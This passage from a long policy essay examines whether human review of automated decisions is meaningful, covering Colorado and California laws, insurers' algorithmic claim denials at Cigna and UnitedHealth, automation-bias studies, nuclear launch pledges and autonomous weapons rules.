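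The point about correlation is correct. Suppose the tool and a careful manager each judge 90% of applicants correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree about 82% of the applicants (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1) even if the manager never sees a score, and they will agree more often as both improve. The test in the SCHUFA case has the same weakness. The adopted trigger, as Staney quotes it, depends on the firm having reviewed the output, but seeing a score doesn't prove influence either.

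Consumer groups thought the draft rules were too lenient. In joint comments, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the rules as a step forward but warned that firms could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Standard 2 gives some support to that worry, because an employer could tell managers to write, after every hire, that the interview mattered much more than the score.

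The regulator answers both sides with its list of evidence that can rebut the presumption. A firm can rebut it by showing real human review, which weakens the Chamber's claim that the rule makes review pointless. The Chamber wanted to keep most of the listed factors but use them as the test itself. Without a presumption, the burden of proof would shift from the firm to the attorney general, who would have to show that a manager had not really examined an application, using records that only the employer holds.

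Wrongly presuming that software influenced a decision also does less harm than wrongly assuming it didn't. A careful employer would have to produce its interview notes or send out some explanations under the first mistake, whereas rejected applicants might never learn that software ranked them under the second. On balance the presumption seems justified, although its value depends on investigators asking for evidence that a firm can't generate afterwards, such as calendars and records of when managers opened files.

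### A review without AI

Colorado's adopted rules give an employer 10 days to confirm a rejected applicant's request for human review and 45 days to finish the review. Staney reports that AI "may not assist" in the review. The statute already required a trained reviewer who has the authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". Under the August draft, as Byte Back described it, the reviewer should also be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, and the employer should protect the reviewer from pressure by managers.

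The ban makes it less likely that an appeal will repeat the first system's mistake. It is also simpler to apply than a requirement of "meaningful" review, because an investigator only has to establish whether the reviewer used AI. That may still be difficult if the reviewer consulted a chatbot on a personal phone.

The August draft banned the reviewer from using "automated decision-making technology", but the statute excludes tools that only summarise from that category. A reviewer could perhaps have relied on an AI summary of the file without opening the documents. The phrase Staney quotes from the adopted rules would prohibit this if the attorney general reads it literally.

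The ban may sometimes produce worse decisions, because a reviewer without AI may miss something a good system would have found. The ban does limited harm because it applies only after somebody has been rejected and has asked for human review. But perhaps few people will ask, and the employer can refuse if review is not commercially reasonable. Under the August draft, whether review was reasonable depended on factors such as the firm's size and how serious and reversible the harm to the person was. The draft presumed review to be reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied somebody a basic need such as housing.

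### Who can enforce Colorado's act

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties and consumer rights. A rejected applicant cannot sue under the act but can still sue under existing discrimination law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to correct a violation before going to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Crenshaw reports that the department intends to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

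The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the act in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days' work a week. That is not enough time to examine many hiring decisions. A presumption suits a regulator with so few staff because firms have to assemble the evidence, but the department still has to ask for it.

The department can't enforce the law for now. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 act, the US Department of Justice filed its own complaint, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement. KPA, a compliance firm, thought the new statute had overtaken the case in practice. But *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended in October, and Staney reported in December that the suspension would last until two weeks after the judge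 rules. Firms' duties under the act still begin on 1 January.

### California's separate rule for employers

California has also legislated specifically on automated management. In the best-known example of the problem, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at a Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in a little over a year. A lawyer for Amazon explained in a letter, which The Verge published in 2019, that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. The company replied that managers could override the system.

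California's legislature passed SB 7 in 2025. The bill would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they relied primarily on one, a human reviewer would have had to consider other relevant information. The bill would also have required employers to notify workers about a wide range of automated tools. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that the notice requirements were unfocused and would affect businesses using even innocuous tools.

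Its successor, SB 947, became law in 2026. It applies when an employer "primarily relies" on an automated system, and requires a person to corroborate the output. This threshold lies between the other two. An employer can rely primarily on a system without letting it replace human judgement, and a score can materially influence a decision without being the main reason for it. But "primarily" is still a matter of degree, and an employer could claim that the supervisor's own opinion mattered more.

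Corroboration requires more of the employer than notice or an appeal, because a person has to look for support outside the system. In a warehouse like Amazon's, a manager reviewing a worker's low rate would need to find out whether the conveyor had stopped, whether the worker had been given heavier items than others, or whether he or she had been ill. Checking the rate against the scanner log would not be enough, because the rate comes from that log. If the rate was accurate and the manager found no such explanation, the worker could still lose the job.

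## Doctors' sign-off on insurance denials

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. In many states, a doctor working for the insurer must review a claim before the insurer refuses it for that reason. These rules are older than the recent laws on AI, and doctors at one large insurer have signed off on denials with very little work.

### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

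In autumn 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed his own doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill in a letter signed by one of its medical directors. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the same medical director had refused roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to flag claims for tests or treatments that were not on its list of those accepted for the patient's illness. Medical directors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took about ten seconds. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

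That comes to 100 hours, so one doctor working full time could have signed them all in two and a half weeks. Reviewing each claim for ten minutes would have taken 50,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 150 doctors over the same two months. Yet every refusal had a doctor's signature, so on paper Cigna had followed the rule. A former executive who helped design the system said that colleagues had worried about a "legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers approved it.

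The cost of a proper review had previously protected patients with small bills. According to former executives, processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying the claim was often cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, estimating that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. The savings came to roughly $135 per refusal, so the refusals were worth making only if nobody spent much time on them.

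Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his medical records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though documenting one would normally require a test. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx was simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", used for a small number of fairly cheap procedures. The company said the software checked claims only after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. Cigna said elsewhere that a clinic could resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code.

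Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little, because a list of codes can settle a claim as completely as a neural network can. The point about resubmission is stronger, because a doctor reading the file would add very little if most mismatches are typing errors. But to resubmit, the patient or the clinic has to realise that the code is the problem, and van Terheyden found his letter too vague to tell him much.

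Patients also sued Cigna. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide because they used the algorithm. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

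At that stage the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done. Three of the six patients also lost their PxDx claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produced a particular kind of letter and that these three had not received one. The three had no evidence to the contrary, and it is hard to see where they could have got any.

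### A reviewer who may not disagree

A reviewer can have enough time but no real power to decide. UnitedHealth, another large insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used these estimates to cut off care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance scheme for older people.

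InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers told clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the length the tool projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, staff could deviate by less than five hours either way. An employee could spend an hour reviewing a file and still have to stay within that limit. Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs the tool, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson called it a guide to the care a patient may need.

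The case is still at the evidence-gathering stage. A magistrate judge ruled on the families' request for internal documents (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026) and granted at least part of it in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May the court gave the families until September to submit expert evidence on whether the case could proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The case had not reached trial by late September, when Potter reviewed its progress in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

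### What California added to the signature

California already allowed only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the patients suing Cigna relied on that rule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, strengthened the rule by barring any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. That wording is broad enough to include a list of codes, so Cigna's description of PxDx would not exempt it.

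SB 1120 also requires the clinician to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds has considered none of these. The insurer must make sure that the tool uses information about the individual patient, not only group data, and must let regulators inspect the tool. When the insurer refuses a request, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. A clinician who signs 60,000 refusals a month could therefore get calls about any of them.

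The ban deliberately leaves out approvals. An insurer loses money when it wrongly approves a scan, so it already has a reason to check approvals, whereas a wrong denial harms the patient. A strict reader could still object to automatic approvals, because the same paragraph leaves any "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician.

The law is much less exact about how thoroughly the clinician must review a case. It gives insurers at most five business days for an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one and 30 days for care already given, but its rules for health plans set no minimum review time. They also don't limit how many cases one clinician may handle or require insurers to report how often clinicians overrule the software. A clinician who opened each file for 20 seconds could claim to have considered everything on the list, and an inspector would have no agreed figure to cite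 in response.

Many patients are not covered by the law. Most Americans with insurance through work are in plans that their employer funds itself, and federal law exempts those plans from most state insurance rules, as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains. Federal law does require a "full and fair" review of each of their claims, but no regulator has yet explained what that means when an insurer uses AI.

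### Other states, and the first penalties

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2025, according to KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more states in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington.

Some of these laws have the same weakness that the word "solely" creates in Article 22 of the GDPR. Nebraska prohibits insurers from basing coverage decisions solely on an AI algorithm, according to Mondaq, and Iowa's law is similar. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, is harder to satisfy with a click because it requires the medical director to review each refusal "individually", exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing refusals in batches is hard to reconcile with "individually", although an insurer could present the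 same refusals to the director one at a time.

A few states have started to require data on denials. Washington requires annual reports on denials made with the help of AI, and Utah will make insurers publish their approval and denial statistics from January 2027. Maryland now requires quarterly reports of denials, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. These figures don't show how often doctors overrule the software. But if denials jump in the month an insurer installs a new tool, while its doctors and patients stay the same, the tool is probably making the decisions.

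Penalties so far have been modest. California fined Cigna $500,000 for refusing claims as medically unnecessary without a doctor exercising clinical judgement, according to Becker's *12 payers recently fined by states*. The fine was about a fifth of what Cigna expected to save each year on the nerve test alone. Maryland fined the company $80,000 for automatically reducing what it paid doctors for some appointments, ADA News reported.

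The largest payment came under federal law. The U.S. Department of Labor accused UMR, a UnitedHealth company that runs health plans for large employers, of refusing nearly all claims for urine drug tests without checking whether the tests were medically necessary. UnitedHealth agreed to pay $20.25 million, according to the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*. The case did not depend on AI, but the department's objection that nobody had assessed the claims applies equally to refusals by a sophisticated model. The case also covered employer-funded plans, which state AI laws probably can't reach.

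### How well people check machines

All of these laws assume that a clinician who reviews a case will notice when the software is wrong. Ben Green tested that assumption against existing research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require. The policies can then make a faulty system look acceptable, while the reviewer takes the blame for its mistakes. Green proposed that before an agency uses a system, it should have to produce evidence that people can oversee that particular system.

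Later experiments on professionals give his conclusion some support. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow either. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

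Laziness may not explain that result. Discrimination is often invisible in a single case, because preferring one qualified man to one qualified woman looks reasonable until someone examines several hundred decisions together. Asking each reviewer to concentrate harder would not help much with such errors.

Doctors miss medical errors too, though these ought to be easier to see in the individual case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, and even the most experienced got only 45% right.

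Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of this training. Half the doctors saw correct advice from a chatbot and scored 85% on average. The other half, who saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, averaged 73%. The trial was small, and errors were far more common than they would be in a working system. Rarer errors might do less damage overall, but a reviewer who had seen 200 correct outputs in a row would probably be less ready for the next mistake.

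The design of the review task also affects how often people accept an AI's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Some of them had to correct any error they flagged, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An insurer could therefore get doctors to agree with its AI more often by requiring a form for every override.

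### Agreement alone proves little

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that someone who has abused a partner will do so again. Officers can raise the score if they think it is too low. A 2022 Eticas Foundation audit found that officers kept the system's score in about 95% of cases, and critics often cite this figure as proof that the officers' review is a formality.

As with SCHUFA's credit scores, though, careful officers may agree with the system because it is accurate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system scores 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Two police stations each change 50 scores, so both agree with the system 95% of the time. Officers at the first station change only wrong scores, which reduces the errors from 100 to 50. Officers at the second change scores at random, correcting about five errors but making about 45 correct scores wrong.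 That leaves about 140 errors, more than if they had changed nothing. The agreement rate therefore can't show whether the officers' review reduces errors or adds them.

Override rates are useful when the tool's error rate is known. If a tool makes mistakes in 10% of cases and reviewers overrule it in 1%, they have caught at most a tenth of its mistakes. The error rate is hard to find, but an insurer could estimate it by giving a random sample of claims to doctors who had not seen the tool's output and comparing their decisions with it. Doctors also disagree with each other, so the insurer would need at least two for each claim to learn how much of the difference was due to the tool's errors.

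Appeals are a poor substitute for such a sample. Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed against about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment, and won about 80% of the time, according to congressional committee figures reported by ProPublica. So of every 1,000 refusals, about 200 were appealed and 160 were overturned. We can't tell from these figures how many of the other 800 would have been overturned on appeal. The claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which Potter found circulating again in September, has the same problem. That rate comes from refusals that patients appealed, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

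Time per case is easier to measure, and Colorado now accepts it as part of a firm's evidence that a person really reviewed a decision. But it is mainly useful for showing that a review didn't happen. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds shows that nobody read the files, and is much better evidence against the company than its doctors' agreement with the software. An average of ten minutes might mean that doctors read the files, or that they left them open during phone calls. If a law set a five-minute minimum, some insurers would no doubt program the approval button to appear only after that time had passed.

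Planted errors are the most direct test. The insurer, or preferably its regulator, slips some clearly wrong refusals into the reviewer's queue and counts how many the reviewer stops. American airports have long done something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray scans of real luggage. A few cases are enough to expose a reviewer who approves everything. If a careful doctor would catch 80% of the planted errors, that doctor would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of missing five in a row.

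The planted cases have to look like the tool's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot them and sign off on the rest without checking them. Someone also has to catch any that the reviewer misses before the denial letter reaches a patient. A company that ran the test voluntarily would risk producing evidence against itself, so regulators would probably have to require it. SB 1120 lets California's regulators inspect the software, but its rules for health plans don't require anyone to test the doctors this way.

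## Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The decision to launch a nuclear weapon is the easiest kind to reserve for a human because it is so rare and so destructive. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and several governments have promised to keep the decision in human hands. Autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without an operator, are much harder to limit. People make many decisions before such a weapon strikes, but it may hit a vehicle or person that nobody specifically chose.

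### The nuclear promises

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in a 2022 joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, pledging to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed more narrowly that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published this commitment. Russia did not join either statement.

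Congress added a statement of policy a month later, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. Under it, AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". As a statement of policy, it sets no penalty for a breach.

The Biden administration had also barred federal agencies from using AI to remove the human from these steps, in a framework that accompanied an October 2024 national security memorandum. President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), and that wording appears to cover the framework. Trump also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so there may be a similar rule that outsiders cannot read. Section 1638 remains in force because a president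 cannot repeal an act of Congress by memorandum.

Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, at least by the American account. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent: "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Bessent added that SI, the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence, should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first statement would require human involvement in even a routine decision about where to send fuel, while the second would leave minor strikes to machines.

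Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent described it to CNBC after returning from Shenzhen (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that Stan had already used in reporting on the leaders' September summit (*‘Always under human control’*, 2026). That phrase covers every use of AI and commits neither country to anything specific. The sentence from 2024 is much narrower, but both governments put it in writing and it applies to a specific decision.

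### What "the decision to use" leaves out

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. If an AI did Petrov's job today and reported an attack to the president, the president would still decide whether to respond, so the arrangement would comply with the 2024 wording.

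But the warning may leave the president little to decide. To use invented numbers, suppose the system raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, and the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. False alarms are then 100 times as common as real attacks, so about 99% of alarms are false. A president who has heard only that the system is right on 9,999 days out of 10,000 could easily believe that an alarm is almost certainly real. The 2022 promise handles this case better because assessing a warning is clearly critical to informing the decision, so a person would have to stay involved in it.

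AI could also draft the president's options. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, but the president would have perhaps ten minutes to decide after officers had detected it, checked the warning and made contact. If an AI presents three possible responses, that leaves about three minutes for each. The president can reject them all, but has no time to discover options the system left out, such as waiting for the first impact to confirm the attack. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the president keeps formal authority while the system gains much of the real authority.

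Even the 2022 promise does not clearly prevent this, because an officer who forwards the AI's options is arguably "involved". Allowing more time for the decision would probably help more than adding another person to the chain. To gain that time, a government could decide never to launch on a warning alone, before any warhead has landed, but it would then have to trust that enough of its own weapons would survive.

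The hardest case is a response that a leader authorises in advance, such as a standing order to launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions and nobody in the capital answers. The leader did decide, perhaps years earlier, much as a bank's credit committee decides on a cutoff score. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation. By most accounts, it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker, so people still took the last step. A government that replaced those officers with software could claim to have kept human control over "the decision to use".

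Section 1638 is stronger here because it concerns the execution of the decision and calls for human action at that point. A treaty could close the gap by requiring a living person to give the order after the event that prompts it. Foreign inspectors could not check compliance because states keep their launch procedures secret. Compliance would depend mainly on self-interest, since leaders do not want a machine to start a nuclear war on their behalf. But a state that fears losing its whole leadership in a first strike has the opposite incentive, because an automatic response would make its threat to retaliate more believable.

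### When nobody chooses the target

Suppose a brigade sends 20 drones to destroy enemy tanks. Engineers chose the images used to train the drones to recognise tanks, officials approved the model, a commander picked the area and the hour, and an operator launched the drones. When one drone then finds a vehicle and attacks it, nobody has decided to destroy that particular vehicle, although each person made a decision that led to the attack.

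Many campaigners want "meaningful human control" over such attacks, a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for it. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, so the brigade's drones should not attack if a school bus drives between the tanks. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understood its abilities and their own responsibility for it.

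On this account, the drones could be under meaningful control without anyone approving each attack, and an operator who approved every attack without understanding how the drones recognise tanks might not have meaningful control. This seems philosophically right, but an inspector would struggle to measure either condition.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon also did not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old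 Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the directive's earlier version, noted that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

The enforceable part of the directive is an approval process. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They have to verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator. An auditor inside the Pentagon can easily check whether the officials signed, but they approve a type of weapon, so their signatures don't show how much judgement anyone will exercise over a particular strike.

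Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) pointed out that the directive does not ban any weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", when commanders will most want weapons that have not been fully reviewed.

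### How a weapon avoids the Pentagon's review

Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, where a person may be too slow to approve each shot. This exemption applies only to "materiel" targets, such as missiles and drones, so an autonomous weapon that uses lethal force against people needs senior approval unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver.

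A second exemption, for "semi-autonomous" weapons, is harder to limit. These weapons attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks but not every tank of a given model. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose.

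The same weapon can also be used with or without human approval of each attack. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator must still approve each attack. An inspector who examined only the aircraft could not tell whether approval was required, because that depends on the software and the orders. If an enemy jams the radio link, requiring approval becomes a military weakness, and the commander has a strong reason to change the software and the orders.

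The directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to AI that draws up a list of targets, even though the list may determine who is killed. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target. If accurate, this would be a very serious case of nominal review. Israel's military replied that such systems were only tools for its analysts.

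Trump's June memorandum told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Congress may separately pass a statute, which would be more durable than a directive the Pentagon can rewrite itself. A Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly that is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

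### Limits that somebody could count

International talks have produced a more specific text. Since 2017 a group of government experts has met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator. A weapon still counts if an operator set the parameters of the target beforehand, so the brigade could not escape the rules by programming its drones to look for tanks.

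The draft would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. For the rest, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines the American preference for "judgement" with the campaigners' "control", and "context-appropriate" leaves each army to decide how much of either it needs. But the group also listed ways to provide that control, and four of them involve things that somebody could count or check:

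- the types of target;
- how long the weapon operates;
- the area it covers;
- the number of attacks it can make by itself.

Limiting how long a mission lasts restricts how much a commander delegates to drones, without requiring anyone to approve each attack. Suppose two civilian lorries an hour enter the area where the brigade's drones are searching for tanks, and the drones mistake one lorry in 100 for a tank. A half-hour mission exposes one lorry to the drones, with a 1% chance of a mistaken attack. A six-hour mission exposes 12, and the chance rises to about 11%. The commander's knowledge of the area also becomes more outdated as the mission goes on, so more of what happens depends on the drones' decisions.

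Such limits are also easier to check than "judgement", because a military lawyer could read the drones' settings before launch. The settings would have to be stored outside the drone, since a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own records. A limit of one attack per drone would not cap the total, because a commander who wants 200 attacks could launch 200 drones. A ceiling for the whole operation would prevent that, unless the commander could divide it into smaller operations, each with its own ceiling.

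The draft contains no figures, so a state that let its drones hunt targets for three days across a whole province could claim to have limited both duration and area. The items on the list are also only recommendations, since it begins with "should", while the prohibitions use firmer language.

Two other measures deserve more attention. States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human, including by learning during the mission. This restricts delegation directly. For example, drones that found their search area empty could not widen it on their own. States should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself. The second option matters because an operator can't recall drones through a jammed radio link.

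The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed stricter rules since 2021. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. They would allow other autonomous weapons only within limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and only where no civilians are present.

The ban on targeting people is the clearest rule in these texts. An investigator could test whether a drone's software recognises human figures as targets, without asking how carefully an officer had thought about the attack. The Geneva draft comes close to this ban in one place, where it recommends restricting the weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that would rule out soldiers as targets, although some states would surely dispute the reading. The American directive would allow a weapon that targets people after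 senior review.

The ban would have a military drawback. An army trying to stop an infantry assault under heavy jamming could use autonomous drones against the vehicles but not against the soldiers who got out of them. Soldiers inside the vehicles could still be killed, so the rule would protect some combatants and not others, which may look arbitrary on a battlefield. The ICRC accepts this because it holds that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if the machine would make fewer mistakes than a soldier.

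### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The experts' draft had already been weakened before the treaty's 128 parties met for their review conference. In September 2026 the group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), a supporter of a treaty, called heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that American and Russian diplomats had asked for late changes and deletions.

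More than 100 states wanted new law on autonomous weapons. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarised a Guardian report. A clear majority at the conference backed a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

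The conference works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Løvold describes how delegations weakened the text over the last two days. By Thursday evening some wanted to "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate". On Friday the proposed protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

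The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Drafting can therefore continue, but because consensus is required, the United States, Russia or any other party can prevent the result from becoming binding.

### The case for and against binding rules

The United States prefers guidelines to a treaty and argues that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Le Poidevin reported that Russia, India and Turkey support that position. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. A commander who launches a drone that can't meet these requirements already breaks the law, whatever technology it contains.

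Supporters of autonomy add that it can protect civilians. In Trump's June memorandum, the White House argued that AI can make operations more precise. A drone that recognises a tank may well do less damage than an artillery barrage on the same field. The memorandum also accused America's competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. If those competitors secretly broke a treaty, which they could do by changing software, the states that kept to it would be at a disadvantage.

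The states that want a treaty reply that autonomous weapons raise new problems. Le Poidevin reports that Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots warn that the weapons may behave unpredictably and make fatal errors. The existing law also relies heavily on judging decisions after the event. If the brigade's drone destroys a lorry, investigators must ask whether the commander could reasonably have foreseen it, and the commander can answer that the drone had performed well in tests.

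The American argument is persuasive about much of the Geneva draft, because many of the draft's prohibitions repeat what the laws of war already require. It is weaker against limits on duration, area and number of attacks. Existing law implies such limits in some circumstances but never states them. A stated limit would let a lawyer stop a mission before launch. It would also restrict how much a commander may delegate even when the weapon is accurate, which the laws of war are not designed to do.

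Cheating is a serious worry because inspectors cannot check software settings as easily as they can count missile silos. A treaty could still influence what arms companies build, what armies train for and which orders soldiers can refuse. States that want a treaty could also negotiate it elsewhere, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. Five European states that border Russia have since withdrawn from the mine treaty, so even a clear and widely joined ban can lose members when they feel threatened.

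### Anthropic's attempt to set a limit by contract

Where no treaty or statute forbids fully autonomous weapons, a supplier can try to impose its own limit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, would not let the American military use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might one day be important for defence.

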